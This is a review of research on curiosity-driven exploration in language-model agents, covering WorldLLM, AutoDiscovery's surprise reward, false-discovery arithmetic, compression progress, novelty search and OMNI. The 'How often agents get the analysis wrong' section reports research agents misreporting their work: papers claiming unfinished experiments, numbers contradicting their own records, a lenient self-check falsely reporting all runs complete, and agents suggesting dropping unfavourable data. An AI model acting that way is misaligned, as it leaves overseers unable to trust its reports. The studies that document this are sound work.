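The trained agent was given 50 steps in each of ten unfamiliar applications, and an average of 20.7 of those steps ran new code. Two other open agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with its full history and screenshots, averaged 20.9 but read about 22 times as much input. The two open agents were general tools for operating software, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the memory from the effect of training on exploration.

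### Hypotheses as a world model

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the older idea of curiosity, because its agent seeks out events that a world model predicts badly. The world model is a frozen language model whose prompt contains a list of written hypotheses. A second copy of the same model proposes new lists. The program keeps a new list if it improves the world model's predictions of recent events, and occasionally if it makes them slightly worse.

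A third component, the experimenter, chooses actions in a text game about watering seeds and feeding animals. It is the part of the system that acts curiously, but it is a small neural network that reads a symbolic description of the game, not a language model.

Levy and colleagues compared three rewards for the experimenter: prediction error, the absolute change in how well the hypotheses predict each event, and the same change averaged over six hand-chosen types of event. The table shows how much the resulting hypotheses improved prediction over the whole run, where 0 means no better than having no hypotheses and 1 means perfect prediction.

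| Experimenter's reward | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| None (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress, by single event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Rewarding learning progress on single events did worse than choosing actions at random because the reward was almost always zero. If the program rejects every new list in a round, the hypotheses stay the same and the reward is zero. The program accepted about 20% of new lists at first and about 2% later. Learning progress requires a learner that improves in small, frequent steps, but this one improved in rare jumps.

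The game was an easy test for prediction error because it contains nothing like a noisy TV. Its complicated events are also harder to predict because they take longer to describe, so the reward led the experimenter towards them. Levy and colleagues do not expect prediction difficulty to follow this pattern in more complex environments. The hypotheses were also fragile, and often listed examples instead of rules. When the researchers reworded the game's messages, the correct outcome was never among the model's top three predictions for any of the growing events.

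### Five commitments

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that most language-model agents merely sample and do not explore curiously. After training, a model is a fixed function from its context (the text it is given) to probabilities for the next token. Sampling more randomly, drawing many answers and keeping the best, or retrieving documents changes the input or the sampling, but not the function. They argue that curiosity requires five commitments, and they propose tests for the first four. The fifth applies only when nobody has set the agent a question.

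| Commitment | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions, not what it will write itself | Score its predictions against what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that made no observations |
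| Act to learn | Choose actions where it expects its predictions to improve | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, but not once the curiosity signal is removed |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the text has left its context | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

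They then judge named systems by their published designs:

- CDE fails the first commitment because perplexity describes the model's own output.
- Reflexion stores written reflections on past failures, and Voyager builds a library of working code. Neither scores predictions about the world, so neither can choose actions to improve them.
- The AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs towards a higher score, work on problems that people supply, so they fall short of the fifth.
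- WorldLLM meets the first four. AutoDiscovery, an automated research system, comes closest to the fifth, but people still choose its datasets.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept the objection that a model with fixed weights can still learn in context, and that this can satisfy the first two commitments. They reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions in order to improve its predictions, and that the improvement is lost when the text that produced it leaves the context. They also address the objection that agents with tools already interact with the world, arguing that interaction is necessary but that the agent must also get better at predicting the world.

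### How much depends on the definition

The language model in WorldLLM is frozen too, so a fixed function cannot be what separates sampling from curiosity. WorldLLM meets the criteria because the surrounding program stores hypotheses and picks informative actions. A coding agent that keeps notes in a file could satisfy the fourth commitment in the same way. Suppose it has two explanations for a bug and runs a test that would tell them apart. The agent's design does not show whether it chose the test for that reason, because that depends on computation inside the model. In such cases, Amayuelas and colleagues say we should conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". By this rule, their main claim that current agents do not explore curiously is too strong.

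The definition also doesn't fully fit the older research. Visit counts and random network distillation have both produced good exploration, but they don't meet the first commitment because they don't predict how the world responds to an action. The third commitment allows prediction error as a signal, so an agent could meet the first four and still have the noisy-TV problem.

The verdict on CDE is based only on perplexity. CDE also has value heads that predict whether the checker will accept an answer, which is a prediction about the environment, and their disagreement shapes what the model writes. This half of the method fails mainly because the heads improve between answers rather than while the model is writing one.

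Whether a system counts as curious depends on the definition, which Amayuelas and colleagues call "computational, not behavioral". Their test for the third commitment could settle the claim that agents rarely act in order to learn, which doesn't depend on that definition, but they report no results from the test.

### Agents that find things and ignore them

The nearest evidence comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command listed in the help text, with a note that it returned the complete solution.

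| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it tried to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent that "saw" a file may only have had the file's name appear in a listing. Clearer names did not help. On SWE-Bench, agents opened a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7% of runs.

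To test whether the agents suspected a trap, the researchers had another language model read the reasoning the agents wrote after each sighting of the solution. It found no case of this. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the agents that left the solution alone never mentioned it. The check had no category for agents that regarded using the file as cheating, and a model may not write down everything that influences it. Still, agents that avoided the file on principle would probably have said so at least sometimes.

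The agents could use the solutions. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37% of runs, and in 53% when prompted at the moment of discovery to reflect on what it had seen. When instructed to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs and solved 82% of the tasks, up from 56%. More reasoning raised use from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. Adding a file-editing tool made agents solve more SWE-Bench tasks but investigate less.

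Amayuelas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that tool-using agents do not improve their predictions from what they observe. Engländer and colleagues did not measure predictions, so their results support only the narrower conclusion that agents often pass up an easy and informative action. The effect of a single reminder also suggests that the problem depends partly on what prompts an agent to look, not only on its fixed weights. The models all date from 2025, and the study does not show how stronger ones would behave.

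Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Models learn from expert demonstrations in which the environment returns what the expert was looking for, so they get little practice at noticing anything else. The researchers tried training on examples with curious first moves, removing and restoring files partway through a task, and inserting misleading steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these made agents use the solutions more often.

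## Surprise as the reward in automated research

AutoDiscovery, the system that Amayuelas and colleagues placed closest to choosing its own line of inquiry, starts with a dataset and no question. It proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them, and looks for results that contradict a language model's predictions. Its reward is based on Bayesian surprise, but the language model is not an ideal learner, and the experiments can go wrong.

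### Scoring one experiment

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that work in a shared conversation. One plans an experiment, another states a hypothesis that predicts the result, and a third writes the code. Others read the output and check whether the experiment followed the plan. The system allows six attempts at the code and one revision of the experiment.

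To measure belief, the program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, with enough randomness that the answers can differ. It does this once before the experiment and again afterwards, with the result in the prompt. It then turns the answers into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. The program starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every proportion as equally likely, and adds 1 to a for each "true" and 1 to b for each "false":

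before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + 30 − k₁)

after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (30 − k₁) + (30 − k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after the experiment. Suppose k₁ = 6 and k₂ = 27. The first distribution is Beta(7, 25), with mean 7/32 = 0.22. The second is Beta(34, 28), with mean 34/62 = 0.55. Although 90% of the later answers were "true", the second mean is only just above one half because the second distribution still includes the 24 earlier "false" answers.

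A result counts as a surprise if the mean belief crosses 0.5, or moves to or from exactly 0.5. This rule has some odd consequences.

| "True" before, of 30 | "True" after, of 30 | Mean before | Mean after | Surprise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 27 | 0.22 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 | 23 | 0.22 | 0.48 | No |
| 0 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.48 | No |
| 15 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Yes |

A near-total reversal, from 0 "true" answers to 29, receives no reward, while a change of one answer receives the full reward if the model was initially undecided.

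Agarwal and colleagues also calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is about 11 bits in the first case. But the reward is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise, so a larger divergence does not increase it. The size of the divergence would be hard to interpret anyway, because it depends on the number of answers, and 30 answers about one experiment are not 30 independent observations. With 10 answers in the same proportions, the divergence would be 3.5 bits.

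The program combines the two sets of answers because the model does not do so by itself. In one test, GPT-4o's mean belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After the researchers showed it 25 statements supporting the claim and 25 against, its mean belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining these answers with the earlier ones gave 0.74.

That test comes from a changelog the researchers added in February 2026, which also revises the scoring. The earlier scoring allowed only two answers, which was too coarse because a model that finds a claim 75% likely may say "true" almost every time. The new version offers five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and lets the model decline to comment. The search reward is now the size of the change in mean belief, which removes the odd cases in the table. The main tests below used the earlier scoring.

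### Searching the tree

Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and a new hypothesis grows out of an existing one. To propose it, the model reads all the experiments on the path back to the root. The program decides which branch to extend with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which scores each branch as

score = average surprise in the branch + C · √(2 · ln N(parent) / N(branch))

N is the number of hypotheses tried so far, and C sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. The second term shrinks as the program returns to the same branch, like the visit-count bonuses used to train agents on video games.

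Suppose C = 1 and a parent has two branches. The first has produced 4 surprises from 10 hypotheses, and the second has produced none from 2. The first scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and the second scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the search tries the second branch. If the next three hypotheses there also produce no surprises, the search returns to the first.

The February 2026 version lets the search go deeper into promising branches, because the earlier rule produced wide, shallow trees with simpler hypotheses. It also starts with eight hypotheses from the root so that the search doesn't narrow to one branch too early.

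### What the tests compared

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared its tree search with four simpler strategies:

- proposing every hypothesis independently;
- following a single chain, with each hypothesis building on the last;
- always extending the branch with the most surprise so far;
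- keeping only the eight best hypotheses at each level of the tree.

AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more distinct surprises than these other strategies and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. All the strategies used GPT-4o and the same definition of surprise, so the comparison tests how well each strategy finds surprises, not whether they are worth finding. With OpenAI's o4-mini instead, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery did no better than always extending the best branch. The researchers suspect that o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates, which left less for a better search to improve.

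They also wrote an ordinary program that tried up to a million subsets of a dataset and ran simple statistical tests in under ten minutes. A language model then turned the results into hypotheses and removed duplicates, leaving an average of 109 surprises. The analyses were shallow and needed some manual adjustment, but they suggest that such surprises are not rare.

### Surprising to whom?

To check whether people were surprised by the same things, the researchers had three people rate each of 1,620 hypotheses. The hypotheses came from four datasets and from searches using four different rewards.

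| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether it is surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Asking the model whether the hypothesis is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model whether the hypothesis is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a model's belief twice predicted human surprise far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But people rated the hypotheses found this way no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings could also mean that surprise has little to do with either.

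The abstract calls the raters "domain experts", which overstates their qualifications. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. The degree did not have to be in the dataset's field. The typical rater judged 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes. Raters who knew the dataset's field well agreed with AutoDiscovery slightly less often (0.62) than those who did not (0.64). The overall agreement rate of 0.67 is higher than the rate at any level of familiarity, so it cannot be a simple average of those rates.

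The survey asked each person how likely they thought a hypothesis was, not how they reacted to the result. Human surprise therefore seems to mean that a person's belief disagreed with the experiment's result. If so, a faulty experiment that contradicted a correct belief would also count as surprising.

In a separate check for faulty experiments, two of the paper's authors examined 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% faithfully carried out. They saw the plan, the system's own analysis and a summary of its review. An experiment can pass both checks and still find a pattern that is there by chance. The paper lists as a limitation that the model sometimes invents variables that are not in the data, which could lead to spurious findings without human oversight.

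### Paying twice for the same finding

In the hall with eight doors, an agent rewarded for information gain earned nothing for opening the same door twice. AutoDiscovery lacked this protection because it ignored earlier findings when it measured the model's starting belief in each new hypothesis. Suppose the model doubts that income predicts body weight, and an experiment shows that it does. The system could then test the same claim separately for men, for women and for people over 40, and earn a reward for surprise each time, although the first result had made the others likely.

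In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran AutoDiscovery three times on each of five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run. For each hypothesis, they asked GPT-5-mini for its belief in the usual way and again after showing it the 25 most similar earlier findings. A result counted as a surprise if it moved the average answer by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

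With fixed beliefs, a run produced about 85 surprises on average, more than two in five of the hypotheses it tested. Measured against the updated beliefs, there were about 32 fewer, so the researchers call 37.5% of the original surprises spurious. This is a net figure, because 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared where earlier findings had pointed the wrong way. The researchers count these new surprises against the method, but a scientist might especially want to know about an exception to a pattern that the agent has just found.

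The model's updated beliefs are an imperfect guide to what earlier findings imply, especially since GPT-4o had dropped its prior belief when shown evidence. The researchers therefore also asked experts in neuroscience and social science, who saw the five most similar earlier findings for each hypothesis. The experts judged that earlier findings substantially implied 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These samples are small, but they suggest that earlier findings do imply some of the surprising results, though perhaps less often than in the model's answers.

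### Changing the reward was not enough

The obvious fix is to reward the search only for results that are surprising under the updated beliefs. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, the search explored different hypotheses but found almost exactly as many such results as before.

The reason lies in how the search works. The reward determines which branch the program extends, but the program then picks at random from a set of hypotheses the model has already proposed for that branch. A better reward does little if the choice within the branch ignores it. The researchers therefore changed how the program picks a hypothesis, in three ways:

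- It compares the model's belief with and without the earlier findings, and drops the hypothesis if they differ by more than 0.2, since the earlier findings have then probably given away the answer.
- Of the remaining hypotheses, it chooses the one least similar to those already tested.
- It removes rewordings of hypotheses already tested during the search, instead of only at the end.

With a budget of 500 hypotheses, the three changes and the new reward together raised the number of genuine surprises by 30.6%, or about 41 per run. About half of this gain came from removing duplicates, as the full method found only 13.4% (about 21) more surprises than the original search with duplicate removal. With the three changes in place, going back to the old reward made little difference.

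The evaluation favoured the method to some extent, because the filter and the final count both used GPT-5-mini and the 25 most similar findings. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can discard hypotheses worth revisiting. Suppose a bug in an early experiment produces the false finding that income has no effect on weight. That finding will shift the model's belief about every related claim, so the filter will drop those claims, and the search may never run the experiment that would expose the bug.

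### A television made of mistakes

Faulty analyses and chance correlations could create a noisy-TV problem in automated research, because both can change the model's belief without teaching it anything true. This is an inference. The main experiments in the two AutoDiscovery papers don't check surprising findings against new data, so they don't show how many were false.

Some arithmetic shows why the problem could be serious. Suppose the search tests 100 claims that the model considers false. The tests detect a true claim 80% of the time and wrongly support a false one 5% of the time.

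| Claims that are actually true | Real discoveries | False discoveries | Share of surprises that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 of 100 | 4 | 4.75 | 54% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 86% |

As a model's knowledge improves, fewer of the claims it doubts turn out to be true, and a larger share of its surprises come from error. An agent rewarded for surprisal develops the same problem when it starts to run out of things to learn.

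Tests can also err in the other direction, by failing to support a true claim. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were cases where the model expected the data to support a hypothesis and it did not. Suppose the model believes 100 claims, 90 of them true. With the same tests, 18 of the true claims would fail by chance and about 9.5 of the false ones would fail correctly, so about two thirds of these surprises would be false.

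An ideal learner would avoid the trap by accounting for the error rate of its tests. Under the table's assumptions, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 14% after one positive test, and from 5% to 46%. Both results are below one half, so neither would count as a surprise under AutoDiscovery's original rule. But AutoDiscovery has no estimate of how often its experiments give wrong results. If the model outputs "false" 30 times before a positive test and "true" 30 times after it, the mean belief rises from 0.03 to 0.50, which earns the reward.

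The search also offers many chances for false results. If none of 500 hypotheses were true, tests with a 5% false-positive rate would still support about 25 of them. The prompts encourage the agents to build new variables, focus on subsets of the data and try complex models, which multiplies the possible comparisons, and none includes an instruction to correct for the number of tests already run. Tree search could make this worse, because if a column of the dataset contained data-entry errors, every hypothesis about it might produce a surprise and the program would keep returning to that branch.

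### How often agents get the analysis wrong

Several studies of other research agents have found errors that could produce false surprises. None of those agents was searching for surprise, so the studies show how common such errors are but not how strongly a reward for surprise would lead an agent toward them.

*Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to test hypotheses, gives an example that would fool a surprise-seeking system. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in a dataset but still fitted a straight line. The fit showed a highly significant association that came entirely from those values, while a rank-based test found no significant association.

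An agent can also make false results more likely by analysing the same data too many times. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help companies compare two versions of a product. In some sessions the agent suggested removing the results from unfavourable days. An analyst's time used to limit how many such variations anyone tried, but an agent can try another in very little time.

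The largest test of full research papers is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark built from scientists' unpublished ideas for following up their own papers. Most of the scientists had ties to US national laboratories. Nine of the strongest AI agents available in August 2026 each carried out 15 of these projects, with no time limit, and wrote a paper on each. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, then graded the 135 papers against conditions the scientists had set.

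None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check of research integrity. The most common problems, some of which occurred in the same paper, were:

- a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers);
- reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records (85);
- claims of work that the agent had not completed (68).

In one case, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had run every planned experiment. The program took its list of experiments from the launch code, which had left out four, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

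A paper failed if it broke even one of the integrity conditions. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. GPT-6-Astra was also the model that graded the papers.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original grader, GPT-6-Astra, passed 6, so the exact failure rate depends on the grader. Both graders ranked OpenAI's agents first.

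They also traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, one paper reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but 0.045 was the standard deviation of another experiment. The other 6 were not in the files.

This type of mistake matters for a surprise reward because a misplaced number looks like an ordinary result. If it differs from the model's prediction, it may shift the model's belief just as a real finding would. A second model may also miss the error. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers as correct when the researchers showed it the relevant passages and the closest matches in the files.

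Agents also fail to change their beliefs when they should. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorted the failures of a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on two benchmarks where the agent must discover a hidden scientific law. On the physics benchmark, the most common failure was making claims that the agent's own data did not support. On both benchmarks, about a quarter of the failures were cases where the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. A reward for changes in belief would go to many of the unsupported claims and would miss the discoveries lost when the agent kept its hypothesis.

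Yu and colleagues write that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress". Their system, EpiCompass, keeps every hypothesis in a tree and retests each one on all the data so far, so that its reading of any one result has to fit the others. Its accuracy was up to 21% higher than that of the best rival method. The graders know the hidden law, so accuracy measures whether the agent found the truth, unlike AutoDiscovery's count of surprises.

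### Surprises that people followed up

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed AutoDiscovery with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, published in September 2026, reports on University of Washington students who spent several weeks using the tool on ten projects and examining its output. The report describes four of the projects.

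The closest analogue to the noisy TV was a set of 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. The students found about half of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses illogical and none worth pursuing. They concluded that the system judges surprise against real-world measurements, so artificial numbers misled it. When they gave it measurements from real reactors, it produced about 15 possible leads. Their explanation fits the idea that a model can be surprised by how a dataset was made rather than by anything in nature, but it comes from one group and covers one failure.

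Another group found that the routine tests used to check lithium batteries might wear them out. The evidence was only a correlation, and the students would need a controlled experiment to confirm it. A third group was building proteins that switch on under light. AutoDiscovery suggested that successful designs hold the light-sensitive part in place at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. This matched every design the group had tested in the laboratory. It also matched a long-established principle of how proteins bind, so the finding was correct but perhaps not very new.

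The best evidence that a surprise can hold up in further tests comes from cancer research. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery, searching a large public cancer dataset, found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that researchers had considered relatively inactive immunologically. Working with the health system Providence, the team found the same pattern in a separate group of patients, then examined tumour samples and saw immune cells around the tumours. Ai2 does not say how many other surprises the team examined before choosing this one, so the case shows that the method can succeed but not how often.

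AutoDiscovery's reward does not include a repeat test like the one on the second group of patients. In the worst row of the earlier table, where only 1 doubted claim in 100 was true, 86% of surprises were false. If every surprise also had to pass the same test on a second, independent dataset, the expected number of false surprises per 100 claims would fall from 4.95 to 0.25 and the number of real ones from 0.8 to 0.64, so about 28% of the remaining surprises would be false.

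A second dataset removes chance results but not faulty analysis, since the same bug would affect both, so someone also has to check the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two papers in which the reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented results. In five cases a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, but each time the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check the others' work, caught the mistake before the final draft.

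## Can the worth of a question be written as an objective?

Even if a careful reviewer removed every false result, so that an agent earned reward only for learning true things, the agent could still spend all its time on facts that nobody needs. There are far more facts than anyone could use, and many, such as the number of tiles on a station floor, are easy to learn.

### A table of random entries

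Suppose the hall with eight doors also contains a printed table that never changes. It has 1,000 entries, each one of 16 symbols chosen at random. The agent can read one entry per look. Before it reads a new entry, it gives each symbol a probability of 1/16, and afterwards it knows the symbol, so it gains 4 bits.

The table is not noise, because an entry stays the same however often the agent reads it. Once the world model has memorised an entry, its error there drops to zero, and a learning-progress objective rewards the whole drop. Subtracting noise does not reduce this reward, because there is no noise to subtract. The figures below assume an ideal learner that knows the television's odds. The last row is a trial that settles whether a drug works, when the agent thinks both answers are equally likely.

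| Observation | Surprisal | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One look at the television | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Picture behind an unopened door | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Unread entry in the table | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Result of the drug trial | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With 100 looks, an agent rewarded for information gain reads 100 entries in the table, collects 400 bits and never opens a door. The agent rewarded for surprisal collected the same total from the television. The table runs out after 1,000 looks, but a library of such tables might never run out.

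Better estimates of information gain would not help measure a question's worth, because information gain depends only on probabilities. "Does this drug work?" and "Is entry 412 one of the first eight symbols?" are both equally likely to be answered yes or no, so answering either one gives 1 bit of information.

An agent with a task can instead value a fact by how much knowing it would improve the agent's decisions. The trial result changes what a doctor prescribes, and entry 412 does not. This works when the agent can foresee which decisions a fact will affect, which is often impossible in basic research. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages.

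### Compression progress

The boldest claim that a formula can capture what is interesting comes from Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces the record. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

r_intrinsic = length of the record under the old program − length under the new program

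Both programs must reproduce the same record. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short piece of code that shortens the description of many falling objects, so finding it earns a large reward. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

The theory explains art and humour in the same way. A good joke combines familiar ideas so that the listener suddenly needs fewer bits to describe them together than separately. A song is interesting while the listener is still learning its pattern, and dull if the pattern is already familiar or seems too hard to find.

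This theory handles the random table better than information gain does. A random table has no description much shorter than itself, so after one reading the record takes 4,000 bits under any program, and the reward is zero. If the agent reads the table again, it can save nearly 4,000 bits by discovering that records can repeat. It makes that discovery only once, so later tables give no reward.

That result depends on counting the length of the whole program, including whatever it has memorised. Schmidhuber also suggests using a neural network of fixed size and measuring how much its predictions improve. Such a network could memorise the table in its weights, and if the weights don't count towards the length, the agent gets the full 4,000 bits. The paper also lists information gain as an approximation of compression progress, although the two give completely different results for the table.

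Even the strict version has trouble with tables that follow a pattern. Suppose an arbitrary 60-bit rule generates the 1,000 entries. Finding the rule saves about 3,940 bits. If the same rule generates a table of 100,000 entries, finding it saves almost 400,000 bits, although the agent has understood nothing more. Anyone can invent more rules and tables, so there is no limit to the number of pointless discoveries.

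The strict version also undervalues isolated facts. If one of 16 compounds is the antidote to a poison, recording which one takes 4 bits, and learning it does not shorten the description of anything else. The strict version therefore assigns no value to learning the antidote, for the same reason that it assigns none to learning the random table.

Schmidhuber argues that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future, so agents with limited computing power should have curiosity built in. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. His evidence about art and humour consists of examples like the juggling. He calls these anecdotal and proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy learning most when their predictions improve fastest. In the later monster game, progress influenced some players' choices, but on average much less than success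 did.

### Searching without a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley drew the opposite lesson, that people should stop trying to write down ambitious goals. In a 2011 experiment, they evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search selected robots that finished closest to the exit. The other, novelty search, ignored the exit and selected robots that finished far from where earlier ones had.

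The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so robots that got nearer to it were often on the wrong path. Selecting for closeness solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious goals are generally misleading in this way, because the steps that lead to a great invention rarely resemble it. They recommend collecting interesting things without knowing where they lead, and they think what makes something interesting is hard to define.

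Novelty search also optimises a measure. The researchers chose to compare robots by where they finished, and in a walled maze a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. If they had compared the exact sequence of wheel movements, the search could have produced new sequences forever without leaving the first corridor. If the maze had no outer wall, robots could have earned novelty by driving ever further away. In the hall, a search for new observations would read the random table to the end. The researchers' knowledge of which differences matter was part of the solution.

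This reply doesn't refute the warning about ambitious goals, but it means that novelty search still has an objective. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which Lehman and Stanley later co-wrote, makes a similar point. It describes novelty as one of several measures that an agent can exploit by producing solutions that differ only superficially.

### Borrowing people's sense of what is interesting

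OMNI instead uses a language model to judge what is interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned some of their taste, even if nobody can express it as a formula.

Zhang and colleagues' system chooses which tasks an agent should practise. It first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, a form of learning progress. They point out that this still leaves endless pointless tasks, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different ways. So the system gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and uses it to predict which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the practice weight of every task predicted to be boring by 0.001.

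The main test used *Crafter* without its survival elements. The researchers treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were improving equally on all the learnable tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the filter and 0.6% with it.

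| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 78% |

Each figure is the median of ten runs, and a task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The filtered agent also learned more tasks overall, 82 against 55 for learning progress alone, even though most of those tasks were boring and it rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood soon learns to collect several.

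The language model did almost as well as a filter built from the researchers' own labels. But those labels were easy to match, because the boring tasks were repeats of interesting ones or, in two further tests, combinations or rewordings of them. Recognising that "gather wood" is the same as "collect wood" takes much less judgement than deciding which of two new questions deserves a year's work. OMNI would probably pass the random-table test, since language models are trained on enough text to rate memorising random symbols as a waste of time.

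*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea by having a model invent new tasks and write the code for them. A model then compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly new.

*SENSEI* (2025) combines a learned measure of interest with the older kind of curiosity reward. A model that can read images judges which of two pictures is more interesting, and the program turns these judgements into a reward. The agent learns to reach interesting situations and then explore from there towards whatever its world model is uncertain about. In both test environments it collected more of the designers' reward than Plan2Explore, which seeks only uncertainty.

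Those environments may make a model of human taste look better than it is, because people decided what to reward in them. Burda and colleagues had a similar suspicion about video games, whose designers place interesting things for players to find. Amayuelas and colleagues add that SENSEI's measure of what is interesting is fixed before exploration begins, so nothing the agent discovers can change it.

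### What scientists want to pursue

The largest study of whether models share experts' taste is Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted the puzzle each addressed. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint authors' own. They sent each author five of these hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing the author would be to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

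Language models were poor substitutes for these scientists. The researchers gave three models the same instructions and scale, and none of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about an eighth of the variation. The models rated nearly everything a little above average, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. These models were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

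Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the ratings to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best ready-made reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |

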